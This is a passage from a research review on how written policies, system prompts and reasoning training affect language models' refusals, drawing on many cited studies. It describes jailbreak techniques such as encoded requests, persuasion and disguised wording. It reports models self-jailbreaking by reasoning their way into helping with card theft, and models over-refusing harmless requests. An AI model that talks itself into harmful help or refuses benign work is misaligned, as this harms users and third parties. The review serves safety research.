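where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training lowers the loss, so it raises Δ for harmful requests and lowers it for harmless ones. A second term of the same form rewards keeping the two kinds of request distinguishable by harmfulness. A third penalises changes in the remaining dimensions, which hold whatever else the model needs to write a good answer.

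They trained on the same 200 questions and tested on two other sets of harmful requests. On MaliciousInstruct, the eight models complied with an average of 46.9% of requests with no statement, 9.8% with Meta's prompt and 1.6% with the optimised version. On AdvBench, the figures were 49.4%, 10.3% and 1.4%. False refusals on new harmless questions fell from 7.1% with Meta's prompt to 2.0% with the optimised version, and the quality of ordinary answers stayed about the same. When they added text from an automated attack to the AdvBench requests, the models complied with 54.1% of them with no statement, 13.3% with Meta's prompt and 3.1% with the optimised version.

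Removing parts of the loss also tested the two hypotheses. Without the refusal term, training still rewarded separating harmful from harmless requests, but compliance returned to 7.8% on MaliciousInstruct and 10.0% on AdvBench, close to the results for Meta's original wording. Without the harmfulness term, compliance stayed low, at 1.8% and 0.5% respectively. Training for recognition alone did little to reduce compliance, probably because the models already recognised these requests as harmful.

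Optimising the prompt made the model refuse more accurately without giving it a clearer rule or a better reason. When Zheng and colleagues looked up the nearest word to each adjusted list of numbers, they got back almost exactly the original text. Some of a written policy statement's effect may therefore come from properties of the text, other than its meaning, that a human reader would never notice.

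Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Please refuse to answer me!*, reduce false refusals with an extreme safety prompt, which is useful because its effect on refusal is so strong and general. They found that when a model wrongly refuses a harmless request, words that would begin an answer are still among its candidates for the next token, but it doesn't choose them. Their method compares the model's token probabilities with and without the prompt to identify the refusal tokens the prompt favours, then adds or removes this preference depending on the request. On five benchmarks, this cut refusals of harmless requests by 10.35% on average and raised refusals of malicious ones by 0.13%.

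### A helpful prompt can raise refusals too

Both hypotheses assume that the safety content of the prompt causes the extra refusals. The benchmark paper SORRY-Bench, from the same period, gives some reason to doubt this. It tested five models on 440 unsafe requests with no system prompt, with one that stressed both safety and helpfulness, and with one that stressed only helpfulness.

The safety prompt lowered every model's harmful compliance rate, by 8 to 16 percentage points. The prompt that mentioned only helpfulness also lowered it, by 2 to 11 points. Llama 3 8B complied with 22% of requests with no system prompt, 9% with the safety prompt and 11% with the helpfulness prompt, so most of the improvement came without mentioning safety. Llama 3 70B's rate fell from 35% to 19% with the safety prompt but only to 34% with the helpfulness prompt.

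One possible reason is that developers often include a system prompt in their safety training data, so the presence of any system prompt makes the model behave more as it did in training. Whatever the cause, researchers who compare a policy statement with an empty system prompt can attribute to the policy an effect that any system prompt would have. The ablation included no harmless requests, so it can't show whether the system prompt changed how well the model tells harmful requests from harmless ones or only how readily it refuses.

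### Seventy-two prompts and 13 models

In 2026, Gupta and Tanwisuth ran the most thorough test of the two hypotheses. They wrote 72 prompts in eight families, each giving the model a different priority: answering directly, refusing unsafe requests, asking for clarification, relying on evidence, obeying higher-ranking instructions, distrusting quoted text, offering safe help, or treating harmful text as material to analyse. Each family had three levels of clarity, with three wordings per level.

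A vague prompt from the refusal family instructs the model to avoid "helping with unsafe requests". An explicit prompt specifies what to refuse, such as dangerous practical guidance, and instructs the model to refuse briefly. The clearest prompts add a fallback for doubtful cases, such as asking the user a short question.

They ran ten open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 850 requests from HarmBench and XSTest, of which 600 were unsafe and 250 safe. They also ran GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on much smaller samples. For each model, family and clarity level they calculated d' and c, then asked how much of the variation each factor explained. Their measure is partial eta squared:

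η² = SS_effect / (SS_effect + SS_error)

SS_effect is the variation associated with the factor, and SS_error is the variation that none of the factors explains. A value of 0 means the factor made no difference, and a value near 1 means it accounted for much more variation than was left unexplained.

| Factor | Effect on d' | Effect on c |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | .914 | .942 |
| Prompt family | .080 | .286 |
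| Clarity | .014 (not significant) | .188 |

The choice of model mattered far more than anything in the prompt. The prompt family had a small effect on how well models separated harmful requests from harmless ones, and a much larger effect on how readily they refused overall. The average criterion, which is lower when a model refuses more readily, was 0.553 with prompts that stressed answering and 0.302 with prompts that stressed refusing. All 13 models shifted in this direction. For a model with a d' of 2.4, near the average, that shift would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 74% to 82% and refusals of harmless ones from about 4% to 7%.

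The differences in d' were small and did not favour the safety prompts. Prompts that stressed answering had the highest average d', 2.46, compared with 2.25 for those that stressed evidence and 2.28 for those that stressed clarification. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, which counts a clarifying question as a failure to refuse a harmful request even if the model provided no harmful information.

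Clearer prompts had no reliable effect on discrimination between harmful and harmless requests. Average d' was 2.36 for vague prompts, 2.35 for explicit ones and 2.41 for those with a fallback, while the criterion fell from 0.506 to 0.435 and then 0.363. At a d' of 2.4, moving from vague prompts to those with a fallback would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 76% to 80% and refusals of harmless ones from about 4% to 6%. A developer who spells out a policy and tests it only on harmful requests would miss the extra false refusals and might conclude from the higher refusal rate that the model understands the policy better.

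However, some of the clearer prompts also tell the model when to refuse. Among the prompts about answering directly, the vague ones never mention refusal, but two of the three with a fallback include such instructions. Prompts in several other families gain similar instructions at the clearest level. These mentions of refusal may account for some of the fall in the criterion, so a clearer prompt without them might have a different effect.

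The results also provide little evidence about the effect of explanations. None of the 72 prompts names a harm category such as fraud or weapons, or explains why a given kind of request is harmful. They test the related question of whether more precise instructions improve discrimination. The main analysis also compares the prompts with one another and leaves out the condition with no system prompt, so the effect sizes do not measure the benefit of adding a policy statement where there was none.

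The evidence on the strongest models is limited. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 XSTest requests because of the cost. They compared all 13 models on the same 28 requests, only eight of which were unsafe, so a single request could change a model's refusal rate on unsafe requests by 12.5 percentage points. The pattern still held on this subset, where prompt family had effects of .060 on d' and .215 on c. It also held for the ten open-weight models on their full set, where the effects were .063 and .360.

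The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that saw only the reply. Its weak overall agreement with the human rater matters less here because d' counts both safe help and compliance as non-refusals. Of the 27 replies the rater labeled safe help, the judge labeled 15 compliance, which doesn't affect d', and six refusals, which does. The judge agreed with the rater on 18 of the 21 replies the rater labeled refusals. But all the replies in this check came from the three frontier models, so the judge was not tested on the ten models that supplied most of the data.

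### General statements, rules and principles

A statement that names the forbidden act might help where a general appeal to safety doesn't, because it gives the model something specific to check for. Zheng and colleagues tested this unintentionally, since their short prompt is Meta's prompt without the list of forbidden kinds of content. Across the eight models, 3.4% of replies to harmful questions were harmful with the short prompt, compared with 0.5% with the full one. The models refused harmless questions at almost the same rate, 1.6% with the short prompt and 1.9% with the full one.

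Naming what is forbidden seems to help the models tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Most of the gain comes from Mistral Instruct 0.1, but without that model the full prompt still produces fewer harmful answers, 0.2% against 0.7%. The full prompt is also much longer and contains other instructions, such as those on bias and nonsensical questions. The improvement may therefore come from the list of forbidden content or from the extra length and repetition.

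A student in a Harvard course on AI alignment and safety varied the level of detail in the prompt. The minimal prompt was a few sentences telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Another listed eight principles, such as putting harmlessness first and respecting privacy. The longest had about thirty lines of rules, many of which named forbidden content such as weapons, fraud and identity theft. The student tested the prompts separately and in combination on two 8-billion-parameter models, one with little safety training and one with a great deal. Each of three runs used 200 harmful requests and 200 pseudo-harmful ones.

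With every prompt, the model with little safety training refused far more harmful requests. Rules produced more of these refusals than principles did, but the two did not differ consistently in false refusals. The minimal prompt caused noticeably more false refusals than either. The student guessed that a model given a vague instruction to be safe errs on the side of refusing.

This seems to conflict with Gupta and Tanwisuth's finding that vague prompts made models less ready to refuse, but the two studies used "vague" for different things. The minimal prompt in the course experiment includes an explicit instruction to refuse unsafe requests, whereas many of the vague prompts in the larger study don't mention refusal or safety. A short instruction to refuse could well cause more false refusals than a long policy that also specifies what is allowed.

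The course results did not hold consistently across other models. On the hardest requests, the principles gave the fewest false refusals with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the rules gave the fewest with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Results varied widely between the three runs, and the student did no significance tests. The long prompts also combine a more detailed policy with an instruction to explain refusals.

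Under the best conditions, prompting brought the less safety-trained model within 5% of the heavily trained model's refusal rate on harmful requests, with about half as many false refusals on the hardest pseudo-harmful requests. This comparison makes prompting look a little better than it is, because the heavily trained model refused 98% to 100% of those pseudo-harmful requests, a rate that is easy to improve on.

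A statement can also ask the model to look for a particular kind of harm without listing any rules. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) studies harmful requests whose parts are scattered through a long text. It reports that all three tested models became safer when the prompt asked them to consider the danger of the combined information. The effect on harmless but sensitive requests varied by model. The instruction directs the model to put the pieces together, a step it might otherwise skip, so better recognition of harm is a more plausible explanation for the improvement here than it would be with obviously harmful questions.

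### A policy about the wrong thing

Another way to test whether a model responds to the meaning of a policy is to state one that doesn't apply. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) did this with models that answer questions about images. Its 900 test questions were harmless, but each was vague, rested on a false premise, or asked for something the image couldn't show, so the right response was to decline for lack of evidence.

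They compared three instructions with no instruction. The matching policy told the model to refuse if the image did not contain enough evidence. The mismatched policy told it to refuse dangerous or illegal requests and answer safe ones normally. The general policy told it to refuse anything that "should not be answered", without specifying what that included. All three asked for an explanation. They tested each instruction in two positions, before the question like an ordinary policy statement and after it like a reminder. The table gives the share of questions that each model refused, first with the instruction before the question and then with it after.

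| Model | No instruction | Matching policy | Mismatched policy | General policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9% | 40.9% / 33.3% | 27.1% / 24.2% | 55.3% / 47.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6% | 65.4% / 57.3% | 32.9% / 26.8% | 57.4% / 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7% | 65.0% / 79.9% | 33.1% / 32.3% | 56.2% / 62.0% |

The two larger models largely ignored the mismatched policy, as they should. The smallest model refused nearly twice as often when the policy came first, although none of the questions were requests for anything dangerous. It cited danger as its reason for only 12 of the 900 questions. The policy about harm made it more likely to refuse in general, much as the readiness hypothesis would predict, but its stated reasons did not indicate that the policy was responsible.

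The two larger models refused more often under the matching policy, which names the rule that applies, than under the general policy, but the smallest model refused less often. The matching policy made the stated reasons more accurate. When the instruction came before the question, 77% to 86% of refusals under the matching policy cited missing evidence, compared with 67% to 78% under the general policy. A specific rule may therefore improve the explanation users read even when it doesn't raise the refusal rate.

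Moving the matching policy from before the question to after it lowered refusals by about 8 percentage points in both InternVL3 models but raised them by 15 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. More individual outcomes changed than these averages show. Depending on the model and policy, moving an instruction switched between 14% and 24% of outcomes from answer to refusal or the reverse. Developers therefore can't assume that a reminder after the request will produce more refusals than a policy statement before it, at least for ordinary questions. The effect could be different for jailbreaks, because a reminder comes after the attacker's text.

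These measurements cover real refusals, but not refusals of harmful requests. All 900 questions were unanswerable, so the refusal rates can't show whether the policies also made the models decline questions they could have answered. The gap between the matching and mismatched policies shows that models respond to a policy's content, but not that they apply it more accurately.

### Applying a policy the model has not seen before

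Most of the policies discussed so far forbid things that models already learn to refuse in training. A company may also have its own rules, such as a bank's rule against discussing particular investments, and for these the written policy has to supply information the model lacks. If stating a policy ever helps a model recognize requests that violate it, it should help in these cases.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models apply unfamiliar written policies. It measured classification rather than refusal. A model read a finished conversation between a user and a chatbot, and a policy of about 16 to 33 rules, and had to list every rule the conversation broke. The benchmark has 1,000 conversations in ten areas, including privacy, fraud and sexual content, each with three policies of increasing difficulty.

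In the easiest policies, each rule applies independently of the others. The next level adds exceptions and conditions, so whether an act is allowed can depend on the situation. The hardest level rewrites the policy in invented terms, which the policy itself defines, so that a model can't rely on prior knowledge about safety. The table gives the share of cases in which two models listed exactly the right rules. The models either read the whole policy at once or judged one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already picked out.

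| Model and task | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

OpenAI built GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B to check content against a policy supplied in the prompt. When the rules had exceptions and conditions, the model almost never got the full list right after reading the whole policy, but it succeeded in 42.3% of cases when it took the rules one at a time. It could apply many of the rules but failed to combine them correctly. For such a model, pointing to the relevant clause could help more than supplying the whole policy. A model might also find the clause on its own, by retrieving or recalling it while reasoning about the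 request.

When applying separate rules, models often erred by matching a keyword in the conversation without checking the rule's scope or who was speaking. GPT-5.5, for example, sometimes blamed the chatbot for a claim that the chatbot had only quoted or had denied. When applying exceptions, models tended to rely on a single phrase that seemed to fit and missed other details that ruled the exception out. A written policy does not stop a model from relying on surface wording, because the model can match the policy's own words just as superficially.

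Requiring an exact list of the violated rules is a harsh standard for judging refusal. The conversations broke five to seven rules on average, and a model that found all but one would score zero despite having ample grounds to refuse. The hardest policies are also longer, which may partly explain their low scores. Even so, the steep drop in scores suggests that models apply a policy less accurately when they depend on it more.

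*Compass* (2026), which does measure refusal, supports the same conclusion. It uses 5,920 requests to test whether models follow lists of allowed and forbidden topics from organisations in eight industries. Seven models handled more than 95% of legitimate requests correctly but refused only 13% to 40% of adversarially worded forbidden ones. These figures do not show how often the models would have refused without the policy, so it may have helped somewhat, but it clearly did not make them refuse adversarially worded requests reliably.

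A model also does not necessarily follow a rule that it can state itself. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026), one model's stated policy was to refuse all requests involving threats and intimidation, but it complied with 135 of 207 such requests (65%) in a set that included reworded versions. The model had written the policy itself, so it did not need the policy explained. Either it failed to act on a rule it could state, as in the readiness hypothesis, or it failed to recognize that reworded requests fell under the rule.

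Organisations' policies also complicate what counts as a good refusal. A bank might let its chatbot explain how a loan works but not advise a customer whether to take one, and a customer may ask about both at once. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) tests models on requests that involve several policies. When those policies permit only part of an answer, a flat refusal and a full answer are both wrong. A policy statement that only made the model more likely to refuse would not help with these requests, because the model would replace full answers with flat refusals.

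## Whether the explanation comes before or after the decision

A policy statement in the prompt comes before everything the model writes. A model that writes its own explanation can do so before or after it decides to refuse, and the order limits what effect the explanation can have.

### A reason given after the refusal

Suppose a reply opens with a refusal statement and continues with a rationale. Grouping the token probabilities by part gives

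P(refusal, rationale | request) = P(refusal | request) × P(rationale | request, refusal)

Each token of the refusal statement depends only on the request and the statement's earlier tokens, so the rationale appears only in the second factor. That factor sums to 1 over every continuation the model might write, including an empty one, so it doesn't affect the probability of refusal. Two models with the same first factor therefore refuse equally often, even if only one of them explains its refusals.

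This argument assumes that the weights are fixed. Training on replies that contain rationales could also change the first factor, and the effect may depend on where the refusal statement appears in those replies.

A rationale that follows the refusal can still affect whether the reply relapses into compliance and how the model answers if the user tries again. Suppose a model complies outright with 10% of harmful requests, opens with a refusal for the other 90%, and relapses after 5% of those refusals. It then helps with 14.5% of the requests. Even a rationale that eliminated relapses would lower this only to 10%, because it couldn't prevent the outright compliance. A short refusal also prevents relapses, since the reply ends before one can happen.

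### Safety in the first few tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that, in models that answer at once, safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Not Only About Refusal*, describe the result as shallow alignment, which reinforces the opening words of a refusal without teaching the model to reason about safety. An attack that keeps the model from producing those words can bypass most of the training's effect.

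When such a model refuses and then explains why, the explanation comes after the point where safety training has most of its effect. One remedy is to train the model to recover later in the reply. Another is to have it write its reasons before the visible answer, as many newer models do in hidden reasoning.

### A reason written first

When reasoning comes first, the probability of refusal becomes an average over everything the model might write beforehand:

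P(refusal | request) = Σ P(reasoning | request) × P(refusal | request, reasoning)

Suppose a model is given harmful requests without a jailbreak. In 95% of cases it concludes that the request is harmful, and it then refuses 98% of the time. In the other 5% it concludes that the request is innocent, and it then refuses only 10% of the time. Its overall refusal rate is 93.6%. If a jailbreak reduces the share of correct conclusions from 95% to 60%, the overall refusal rate falls to 62.8%, even though the model is as likely as before to refuse after each conclusion.

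To make refusals more robust, training therefore has to make the model likely to reason soundly even about disguised requests, and make it act on that reasoning.

### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the best-known attempt to do this, which the company used for its o-series reasoning models. The training has five steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
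2. It puts the policy for the relevant harm category into the system prompt and gives the model a request. The model writes reasoning that refers to the policy, and then an answer.
3. A reward model that can read the policy scores the results, and OpenAI filters out the poor ones.
4. OpenAI removes the policy from the prompt and fine-tunes the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer.
5. In reinforcement learning, the model answers further requests. The reward model scores the answers against the policy, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

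The fourth step is the main difference between this method and a policy statement. The examples are drawn from P(reasoning, answer | policy, request), but training raises P(reasoning, answer | request). Because the prompt no longer includes the policy, the model has to learn to recall the relevant parts. An application can then use a short prompt that leaves the policy out. Earlier methods also used written policies, but only to label or score replies, so the model never saw the text.

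In OpenAI's example, a user asked o1 for help avoiding the police, encoded the request, and told the model not to print the decoded message. In its reasoning, o1 decoded the request, went through the policy on facilitating wrongdoing, and noted that the user was trying to trick it. The model explained the refusal at length there before deciding, but the user saw only "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that." If such reasoning makes refusals more robust, it can do so without the user reading it.

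OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better and refused fewer harmless XSTest requests than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time. This suggests that o1 was better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, since a lower threshold for refusing would by itself have increased false refusals. But o1 also differed from those models in general reasoning ability and many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much the policy text contributed.

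### What safe completions changed

For GPT-5, OpenAI kept the policy-based reasoning but changed the decision it leads to. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains the change with two questions about setting off pyrotechnics from a distance. Both asked for the same technical details, but one sounded like an engineering exercise and the other was blunter. The older model o3 answered the first in full and refused the second. In the published excerpts, o3 cites the policy only for the blunt version, so the wording seems to have determined whether the policy appeared in o3's reasoning at all.

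Under the older method, the model decided whether to comply or refuse, largely from the user's apparent intent. Safe completion asks what the model can say without giving dangerous help. The fine-tuning examples teach it to choose between a full answer, a limited answer without operational detail, and a refusal with a brief reason and safe alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

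reward = helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. An answer that seriously violates the policy earns nothing, however helpful it is. A flat refusal may be perfectly safe but still earns little, because it scores low on helpfulness. A well-reasoned refusal with useful alternatives can earn much more. OpenAI thus rewards the visible explanation because it helps the user, while the hidden reasoning before it informs the decision.

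To test the change, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, identical except that one received refusal training and the other safe-completion training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion version was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about equally safe when that intent was clearly good or bad. Its safe replies to malicious prompts scored more than one point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion version's replies safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version's reply more helpful in 30%.

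Yuan and colleagues also compared the production models GPT-5 Thinking and o3. GPT-5 Thinking was safer by 9 percentage points on ambiguous prompts and 10 on malicious ones, though the two models differ in many other ways. Among unsafe replies to questions about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's were of moderate or high severity, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

The controlled test suggests that reasoning about policies before answering works better when it examines the planned answer than when it mainly judges the user. Both versions in the test reason this way, so it doesn't show whether reasoning is better than no reasoning.

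### Policy reasoning against plain safe replies

Researchers have trained models with and without reasoning to find out whether it helps. Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*, used a method called AIDSAFE to generate their training data. Several copies of a language model took turns extending and correcting a chain of reasoning about five written policies, and a final copy removed repetitive or misleading steps. The researchers produced reasoning and replies for 5,000 safety-related prompts this way and added 5,000 general ones. They then fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on this data and, for comparison, on existing replies that contained no reasoning. The prompts for both came from the same two sources.

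The table gives the percentage of safe replies, except in the XSTest rows, which give the percentage of harmless requests that the model did not refuse.

| Model and test | Before training | Plain replies | Policy reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, BeaverTails | 76.0 | 79.6 | 96.0 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 31.0 | 33.5 | 86.0 |
| Mistral, jailbreaks | 51.1 | 67.0 | 94.0 |
| Mistral, XSTest | 98.8 | 87.6 | 91.8 |
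| Qwen 2.5, BeaverTails | 94.1 | 88.0 | 97.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, WildChat | 95.5 | 59.4 | 96.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, jailbreaks | 72.8 | 59.5 | 95.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, XSTest | 99.2 | 98.0 | 93.6 |

The jailbreak results are striking because neither dataset was built to include jailbreaks. For Mistral, reasoning also produced fewer false refusals than the plain replies, so the model didn't improve just by refusing more readily. But for Qwen, false refusals rose from 2.0% to 6.4%.

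Part of AIDSAFE's advantage probably comes from its replies rather than its reasoning. The plain replies came from older datasets, and training on them made Qwen less safe and cut its score on a general knowledge test from 75.8% to 55.7%. A fairer comparison would keep AIDSAFE's replies and remove only the reasoning.

Kumarage and colleagues also trained models on reasoning that a single model had written in one attempt. These models were about as safe as those trained on the AIDSAFE reasoning but produced considerably more false refusals. In this experiment, better reasoning mainly helped the models recognise which requests were harmless.

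### Removing the reasoning from the same replies

The experiments in *STAR-1* come closer to that fairer comparison. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) collected about 41,000 harmful requests, sorted them into eight harm categories and wrote a policy for each category. They gave each request and its policy to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which wrote reasoning and an answer. GPT-4o scored the results for safety, use of the relevant rules and sound reasoning. The researchers then chose a varied set of 1,000 from the 2,368 examples with full marks on all three.

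They trained six models on this set, then trained fresh copies of the same models on the set with the reasoning deleted. Three of the models already reasoned before answering, because their developers had trained them on DeepSeek-R1's output. The other three were instruction-tuned models that answered directly. The table gives the average percentage of safe replies on four tests, including WildJailbreak, a set of disguised requests.

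| Model | Before training | With reasoning | Reasoning deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 35.8 | 90.3 | 54.1 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 45.4 | 93.3 | 79.2 |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 55.7 | 94.6 | 89.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B Instruct | 81.6 | 94.1 | 94.9 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 80.7 | 93.8 | 97.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 85.0 | 91.4 | 97.7 |

Deleting the reasoning lowered the reasoning models' scores by 18.5 points on average. It helped the ordinary models, most clearly on disguised requests, where Llama's safety rate rose from 87.2% to 99.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar reasoning style had disrupted the ordinary models' existing safety behavior.

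A mismatch between the training format and the way a model answers could explain much of this pattern. A reasoning model still writes a chain of thought during testing, but a version trained only on answers has not practiced reasoning about safety in it. An ordinary model has the opposite problem, since it normally answers directly and training on reasoning doesn't match that. The results therefore support matching the training data to the way a model answers more than they show that reasons improve refusals in general. The comparison also left out harmless requests, so the ordinary models trained without reasoning may have scored so well partly because they refused more requests of every kind.

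Another comparison, with the older dataset SafeChain, bears on whether the reasoning has to cite a policy. SafeChain's reasoning discusses safety without referring to written rules. The two models in this test were safe 25.2 percentage points more often after training on 1,000 STAR-1 examples than after training on 1,000 SafeChain examples. STAR-1's strict filtering explains about half of that gap, since a set of examples that GPT-4o scored lower beat SafeChain by only 13.4 points. The rest could come from the policies or from differences between the datasets' requests.

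Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, found a similar split when they removed reasoning from refusals. Their method needs no written policy and no stronger teacher. They tell a model that a request is harmful and that it should refuse, record the reasoning and refusal it writes, and then train it to produce them without the instruction. They scored models on the average of three harmful response rates and one false refusal rate, so lower is better. Without the reasoning, this score worsened from 29.5% to 44.4% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 19.1% to 33.7% for an 8-billion-parameter one. For the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B it improved slightly, from 29.6% to 27.0%. The models still reasoned about harmless requests, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this inconsistency may have confused them.

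The ThinkSafe paper also tests DirectRefusal, which puts the same fixed thought before every refusal. An 8-billion-parameter R1-distilled model trained this way gave harmful replies to only 0.6% of StrongREJECT requests, versus 26.5% after ThinkSafe training. But it refused half of the harmless XSTest requests, compared with 1.6% after ThinkSafe. The fixed thought doesn't depend on the request, so it doesn't help the model distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The ThinkSafe data also included harmless requests with full answers, which would reduce false refusals too.

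### Better judgement or a lower threshold

A third group, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), argues in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* that training on rule-heavy reasoning teaches models to associate the rules with refusing. In their example, a model trained on STAR-1 data with added harmless examples was asked, "How do I beat my wife in checkers?" It connected the question with the policy on harassment and discrimination, reasoned that winning might belittle the wife, and refused. Although the reasoning cited a policy, the word "beat" may well have triggered it.

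The proposed alternative, adaptive safe context learning, keeps 107 rules in an external document. The model decides whether a request calls for the rules, looks up the relevant ones if so, and then reasons about whether they apply. It first learns to imitate about 3,500 examples. Reinforcement learning then rewards safe replies and, for harmless requests, actual answers. An adjustment keeps the model from looking up rules just because it already does so often.

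The table gives average results for Qwen3-8B, which reasons by default, on five safety tests and five false-refusal tests. The last two columns are rough estimates calculated from those averages, counting every safe reply to a harmful request as a refusal.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Safe replies | False refusals | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 68.9% | 5.1% | 2.13 | 0.57 |
| One-sentence reminder in the prompt | 84.2% | 12.7% | 2.14 | 0.07 |
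| STAR-1 training | 91.2% | 18.9% | 2.23 | −0.24 |
| STAR-1 with harmless examples | 84.7% | 15.2% | 2.05 | 0.00 |
| Rule lookup, no training | 96.6% | 22.7% | 2.57 | −0.54 |
| Rule lookup, after imitation | 97.2% | 15.0% | 2.95 | −0.44 |
| Rule lookup, after reinforcement learning | 99.0% | 4.3% | 4.03 | −0.30 |

The reminder changed only the criterion. STAR-1 training changed it further but raised discriminability by only 0.1, and the rise was similar for the 4-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions. Adding harmless examples moved the criterion part of the way back. The original STAR-1 paper reports the same tradeoff on two R1-distilled models. Extra harmless examples cut their false refusals from 31.1% to 21.9% and their safety rate from 94.0% to 90.3%, so discriminability (d') barely changed, from about 2.05 to 2.07. By this measure, learning to cite policies mostly made these models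 more likely to refuse.

Rule lookup did improve discriminability, but the largest gain came with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for handling both kinds of request correctly. That figure also warrants some caution because Qwen3Guard, the classifier that scored the tests, supplied the safety and compliance rewards during training, so the model may have learned to produce responses that this particular classifier scores well. Most of the drop in false refusals occurred on OR-Bench, and the harmless training requests came from a larger set in the same benchmark.

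To test the lookup step, Wang and colleagues rewrote the training data so that the model claimed to remember the rules. A line about retrieving the relevant policies became "According to my safety guidelines". Imitation on this data followed by reinforcement learning gave the worst results of the compared versions on general reasoning tests, such as mathematics and science. They report this loss of general ability, rather than weaker refusals, as the drawback of remembered rules after both stages. Reinforcement learning alone left the models more than ten percentage points less safe. Both versions gave their reasons before the decision, so the test compares looking rules up with recalling them and doesn't show what giving reasons adds.

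### Reasons that survive rewording but not persuasion

*Safety is Not Only About Refusal* suggests why reasoning might protect against some disguises and not others. For their method, RATIONAL, Zhang and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write reasoning about the intent, ethics and likely effects of requests, without any written policy, and fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on the result. Most of the training requests used one of 11 disguises. Some changed the writing style, with slang, misspellings or role play. Others used persuasion, such as false claims of authority or appeals to evidence.

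After training, the Mistral model's attack success rate on new requests in the same 11 disguises was at most 1.5% for each disguise, down from between 15.6% and 67.4%. The rate was no more than 4% for eight other attack methods from HarmBench. The main comparison was with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful content. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a model on plain refusals of the same requests, so the results don't show how much the reasoning added.

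Another of their experiments is more informative about reasoning. They trained Mistral on about 3,000 examples of reasoning about harmless requests only, with no refusals. Attack success fell from 37% to 7% on average across the six changes of writing style, but stayed at 26% on average across the five kinds of persuasion.

A habit of working out what a request means could well explain this difference. Once a model restates a misspelled or slangy request in plain terms, it can refuse as its existing safety training taught it to. A persuasive request is already clear, and it gives the model a reason to comply, which the model may adopt in its own reasoning. In the average over possible reasoning, persuasion gives more weight to reasoning that leads to compliance.

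### Reasoning that argues for compliance

Some models supply such reasons without a persuasive user. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) gave 313 plainly worded harmful requests to models trained to reason about mathematics, code or similar subjects, with no attention to safety in that training. These models gave harmful answers between 60% and 95% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the models they were built from.

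Yong and Bach call it self-jailbreaking when a model's own reasoning removes its objections to a harmful request. One model was asked for a way to steal customers' card details. It wrote in its reasoning that this was a serious crime, then that the user might be a security professional testing defences, and it went on to help. Other models treated the question as hypothetical or looked for legal exceptions. Such reasoning appeared in roughly 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. GPT-5 identified the cases, and its labels closely matched human labels on 250 examples.

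In more than 85% of these cases, the reasoning also correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. In a separate test, the three reasoning models classified 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe when asked directly. RATIONAL's training rests on the assumption that a model will almost certainly refuse once it has reasoned its way to a rejection. The results from these models show that a model can recognise harm early in its reasoning and still not reach a rejection.

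Yong and Bach examined the internal activity of one of the models to find the cause. Training on mathematics and similar problems had strongly raised its general tendency to comply. After a self-jailbreaking sentence, its internal activity also represented the request as less harmful. When they artificially strengthened the representation of harmfulness right after such a sentence, the model began refusing again. This is unusually direct evidence that changes in how a model represents a request during its reasoning affect its final response.

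These models' failures count against the idea that more reasoning on any subject makes refusals more robust. They don't count against deliberative alignment, because none of the models had learned to reason about policies. Training on data with as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning raised one model's refusal rates above 95% on safety tests.

### Unsafe replies after deliberative training

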